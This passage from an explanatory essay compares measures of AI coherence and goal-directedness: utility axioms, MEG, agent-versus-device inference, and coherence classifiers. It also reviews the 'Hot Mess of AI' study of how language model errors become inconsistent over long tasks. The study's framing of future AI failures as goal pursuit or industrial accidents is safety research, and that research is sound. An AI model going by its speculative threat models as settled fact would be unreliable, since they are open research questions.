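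Developers can set the objective separately. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 41.7% to 79.6%. The portfolio study trained one version of the same model towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, and the resulting choices closely matched both targets. In the choice between the two portfolios, the version trained towards 0.0001 should take the risk and the other should refuse it. A penalty for violating the axioms would treat these two versions alike, so the developer would still have to decide how much risk the model should take on its users' behalf.

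## Checking the score against goal pursuit and competence

Most people expect a utility maximiser not only to give consistent answers about lotteries, but also to keep pursuing some outcome and be good at getting it. AI Impacts argues that consistency should help, because an agent that sometimes promotes an outcome and sometimes works against it wastes effort. For example, if two people want to drive to different places and keep swapping seats, they won't get far in either direction. More coherent agents should therefore pursue goals more forcefully on average.

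This seems right for agents that are already trying to achieve something. But an agent can satisfy the axioms without pursuing or achieving a goal, and some agents that violate the axioms pursue goals and achieve them.

### Counterexamples in both directions

An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, so that A ≽ B for every A and B, satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete because it finds any lottery at least as good as any other, and transitive because A ≽ C always holds. Continuity applies only when A ≻ B ≻ C, and this agent has no strict preferences, so it can't violate the axiom. Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, and here both always hold. Whatever the agent does maximises its constant utility function, so knowing that it satisfies the axioms doesn't help us predict anything it will do.

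Other agents have goals but can't achieve them. A chess beginner may have coherent preferences over lotteries between winning, drawing and losing, and still lose every game. In an axiom test, the tester states the probability of each outcome, but in a game the beginner has to work out which move gives the best chance of winning. The axioms don't require that skill.

The earlier made-up agent, which values a chance p of x dollars at x(p + p²)/2, is an example in the other direction. The table compares it with two expected utility maximisers on Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices, where the prizes are $3,000 and $4,000.

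| How the agent values money | First choice | Second choice | Total expected money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of x dollars is x | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | $4,000 | Satisfied |
| Utility of x dollars is √x | $3,000 for certain | 25% chance of $3,000 | $3,750 | Satisfied |
| Chance p of x dollars is worth x(p + p²)/2 | $3,000 for certain | 20% chance of $4,000 | $3,800 | Violated |

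The agent that violates independence has a higher expected payoff than the cautious agent, which is one of the agents that satisfy it. The cautious agent chooses correctly by its own standards, but someone who hired an agent to make money would do better with the violator. In choices of this kind, the violator never gives up more than half of the expected money available, because it values every gamble at between half its expected value and its full expected value.

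If there is only one prize, the violation disappears, and the agent chooses the option most likely to win it, as an expected utility maximiser would. A trader might still exploit the agent by offering it multi-stage bets with different prizes, but many tasks don't involve such bets.

### Predicting a mouse from its goal

Measures of goal-directedness are based on what an agent does in an environment instead of its preferences between lotteries. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

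Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. We start with a candidate goal, such as a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for mistakes, we find the most random policy (rule for choosing actions) that achieves each average utility the mouse could achieve. These policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The mouse moves at random when β is zero and goes for the cheese more reliably as β rises.

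We then choose the β that predicts the mouse's behaviour best, and compare the prediction with a random guess among the n available actions:

MEG = max over β of Σ E[ln P(action | β) − ln(1/n)],

where the sum covers all the mouse's decisions. The best β here is ln 2. This gives moving towards the cheese a weight of 2 and moving away a weight of ½, and so predicts the correct 80%. The mouse's MEG is

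0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

Multiplying the utilities by a thousand doesn't change the score, because the best β becomes a thousand times smaller, so MEG avoids the problem that utilities have no natural unit. But multiplying them by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to agents that do worse than chance, though they use the unsigned version.

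MEG doesn't separate wanting an outcome from being able to get it. A mouse that wants the cheese but can't smell it finds it half the time and scores 0, the same as a mouse that doesn't care. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a small grid where wind sometimes blew the agent towards a cliff along one side. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and 18.9 when it covered four squares along each of two edges, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

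They also had a program search for the utility function that made each policy look most goal-directed. For the larger goal, this raised the score to 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one the policy was designed to maximise. The search can miss the best utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. With the single goal square, it reached only 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true goal.

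To compute MEG, the tester must be able to run different policies in the environment and decide which variables the agent might care about. An axiom test needs only a list of outcomes and the agent's choices. If the variables include the agent's own actions, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for having those actions as its goal, as the twitching robot did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the tester leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score will be misleadingly low.

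One theorem makes the choice easier. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. The tester can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals without waiting for long-term outcomes. However, the scores apply only to the situations tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment.

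### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on fixed reactions. A "device" in their sense responds directly to its inputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. Let G be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the candidate agents, and D the same average over all the candidate devices. If we think both kinds of explanation equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

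P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D).

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents each had one balloon as their goal and made mistakes at some unknown rate. The candidate devices chose each move based on their previous move and whatever was in front of them. There are 24 combinations of previous move and what was in front, and a device assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices before allowing for mistakes. The table shows how well each kind of explanation predicted the triangle's path. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better explanation by about 2.7.

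| What the triangle did | Device (−ln D) | Agent (−ln G) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed its target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results mostly match intuition, but the probability of being an agent doesn't measure how goal-directed something is. The direct route makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The roundabout route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, makes an agent about 98,000 times as likely. The less efficient triangle looks more like an agent because its longer path provided more evidence. The probability also only compares the two explanations, so random movement gets a 92% probability of coming from a device even though neither explanation predicts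 it well.

Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device can depend on the kinds of agents and goals considered. For the triangle that changed its target, Orseau and colleagues used candidate agents that could switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent figure would have been 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the odds would have favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. The agent explanation might also have fit the wall-following triangle better if "stay near a wall" had been a candidate goal, though a simple rule about turning at walls would still have described it well.

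To cover all possible goals and devices, the tester needs a simplicity prior, which gives a higher initial probability to those with shorter descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving the weight for each extra binary digit in a description. But a device's description can include a complete planning program, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed length. This limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Penalising slow programs as well weakens this limit, but if the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues would then penalise complicated goals twice as heavily. The result depends on which penalty the tester chooses, a difficulty that doesn't arise when counting cycles.

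### Policies that suit many goals

Instead of naming candidate goals, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw goals at random. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a post from the same project, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentored, calls the result a measure of coherence. It is the ratio

C(π) = P(π | random goal) / P(π | random policy).

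We find the probability in the numerator by picking a reward function at random and then one of its optimal policies, and the probability in the denominator by picking an action at random for every state.

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, and in each it can stay or move to the other. It has four possible policies: go to room 1 and stay there, go to room 2 and stay there, stay wherever it is, or keep switching rooms. If we give each room a random reward, the optimal policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The two policies that settle in a particular room therefore each have probability ½ under random goals and ¼ under random choice, so their coherence is 2. The other two are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero, so their coherence is 0. A constant utility function still makes every policy optimal, but it no longer affects the score.

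We can't list every policy in a larger environment, so Xu and Rivera generate policies by both methods, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a random goal, then C = q/(1 − q). For a policy that settles in room 1, q is ⅔, which again gives 2. They also use a version that favours simple goals by placing rewards on only some of the possible moves.

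The measure was tested on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck in a state by repeatedly choosing to stay there. Policies designed for a goal did this less often and tended to pass through states with more exits. This is reasonable, because an agent with a goal elsewhere has to keep moving until it gets there. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* applies the approach to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and reports that the classifiers also agreed with intuition about policies unlike those they were trained on.

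Xu and Rivera's evidence about language models is harder to interpret. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using either every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) or one random token from each text. A classifier could use the models' internal activations to distinguish the versions, even when the classifier had been trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat the single-token training as analogous to a sparse reward, but the classifier may only have detected how much feedback each version received. The result doesn't show that either version pursues a goal.

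The measure requires a probability distribution over goals and a way of finding the best policy for each goal. Changing the distribution changes the scores. If rewards depended on moves instead of rooms, going back and forth could be optimal too. The measure also gives higher scores to policies that suit many goals, so an agent that persistently pursued one intricate goal might get a low score.

### Consistency and wealth

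Counterexamples show that compliance and success don't always go together, but they might still do so in most people. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, compared people's consistency in an experiment with their household wealth. Participants in this Dutch experiment, which Echenique, Imai and Saito later reanalysed, divided 25 budgets between two accounts. Choi and colleagues measured consistency by how closely the choices fitted some utility function.

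In a 2011 working paper, Choi and colleagues found that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after accounting for current income, education and family structure. Also accounting for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results made little difference. Men, younger people, and people with more income or education were more consistent.

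Choi and colleagues conclude that consistency in the laboratory captures a decision-making ability that applies across domains and influences important real-world outcomes. The link between consistency and wealth is impressive for such an artificial task, and the controls make it less likely that consistent people are richer only because they earn more. But the link is still a correlation, and something else, such as patience with numbers, might improve both someone's score and their savings. In that case, making their choices more consistent wouldn't make them richer.

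Someone can also be perfectly consistent in this task without being competent at it. A person who puts everything in the blue account in every round has a perfect CCEI, because she maximises the number of blue tokens. But both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue tokens cost twice as much as red ones, she could have had the same chance of winning twice as many tokens by choosing red. The result also isn't specifically about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since the CCEI was only weakly correlated with closeness to expected utility in this experiment.

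### Inconsistent errors in AI systems

The evidence on AI systems is more mixed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 if its average answer is nearly right but individual answers vary.

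In coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded 1 for each automatic check that a model's program passed and 0 for each it failed. If a model passes a check with probability q, its average squared error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence on that check is therefore q. A model that passes half the time scores 0.5, and one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, although the second is more reliable. Because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes rather than how many, a model can become more "incoherent" while making fewer errors.

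Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025. In every setting, errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer answers to the same question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones and about the same accuracy.

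Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The arithmetic above may explain some of the drop in consistency, since a model that goes from always failing a question to sometimes succeeding has replaced a consistent error with an inconsistent one.

The experiment closest to goal pursuit used small models trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their aim at the right point improved faster than their ability to move there steadily. Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias, but is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

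Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. There is good evidence that inconsistency increases over long tasks, but consistent errors don't have to come from a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned a false fact. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined correct answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

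Error-incoherence differs from axiom violation because measuring it requires knowing the correct answers, and checking the axioms doesn't. Suppose the correct ranking is A above B above C, and an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. It makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0, but its preferences form a cycle. An agent that is indifferent among the three and picks at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5 but violates no axiom. These results therefore don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences.

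### Seven mice

The table gives compliance, goal-directedness and competence scores for seven mice in the same corridor as before. Compliance describes each mouse's preferences over food in general, MEG measures how goal-directed it is towards the cheese, and competence is how often it gets the cheese. The clumsy mouse always wants the cheese but sometimes slips and goes the wrong way. The cyclic mouse prefers cheese to nuts, nuts to apples and apples to cheese, but prefers any of them to nothing.

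| Mouse | Compliance | MEG | Gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser that likes cheese | All four axioms | 0.69 | 100% |
| Expected utility maximiser that hates cheese | All four axioms | 0.69 | 0% |
| Clumsy expected utility maximiser | All four axioms | 0.19 | 80% |
| Expected utility maximiser that can't smell | All four axioms | 0 | 50% |
| Indifferent to everything, moves at random | All four axioms | 0 | 50% |
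| Values a chance p of x grams of food at x(p + p²)/2 | Breaks independence | 0.69 | 100% |
| Cyclic preferences between foods | Breaks transitivity | 0.69 | 100% |
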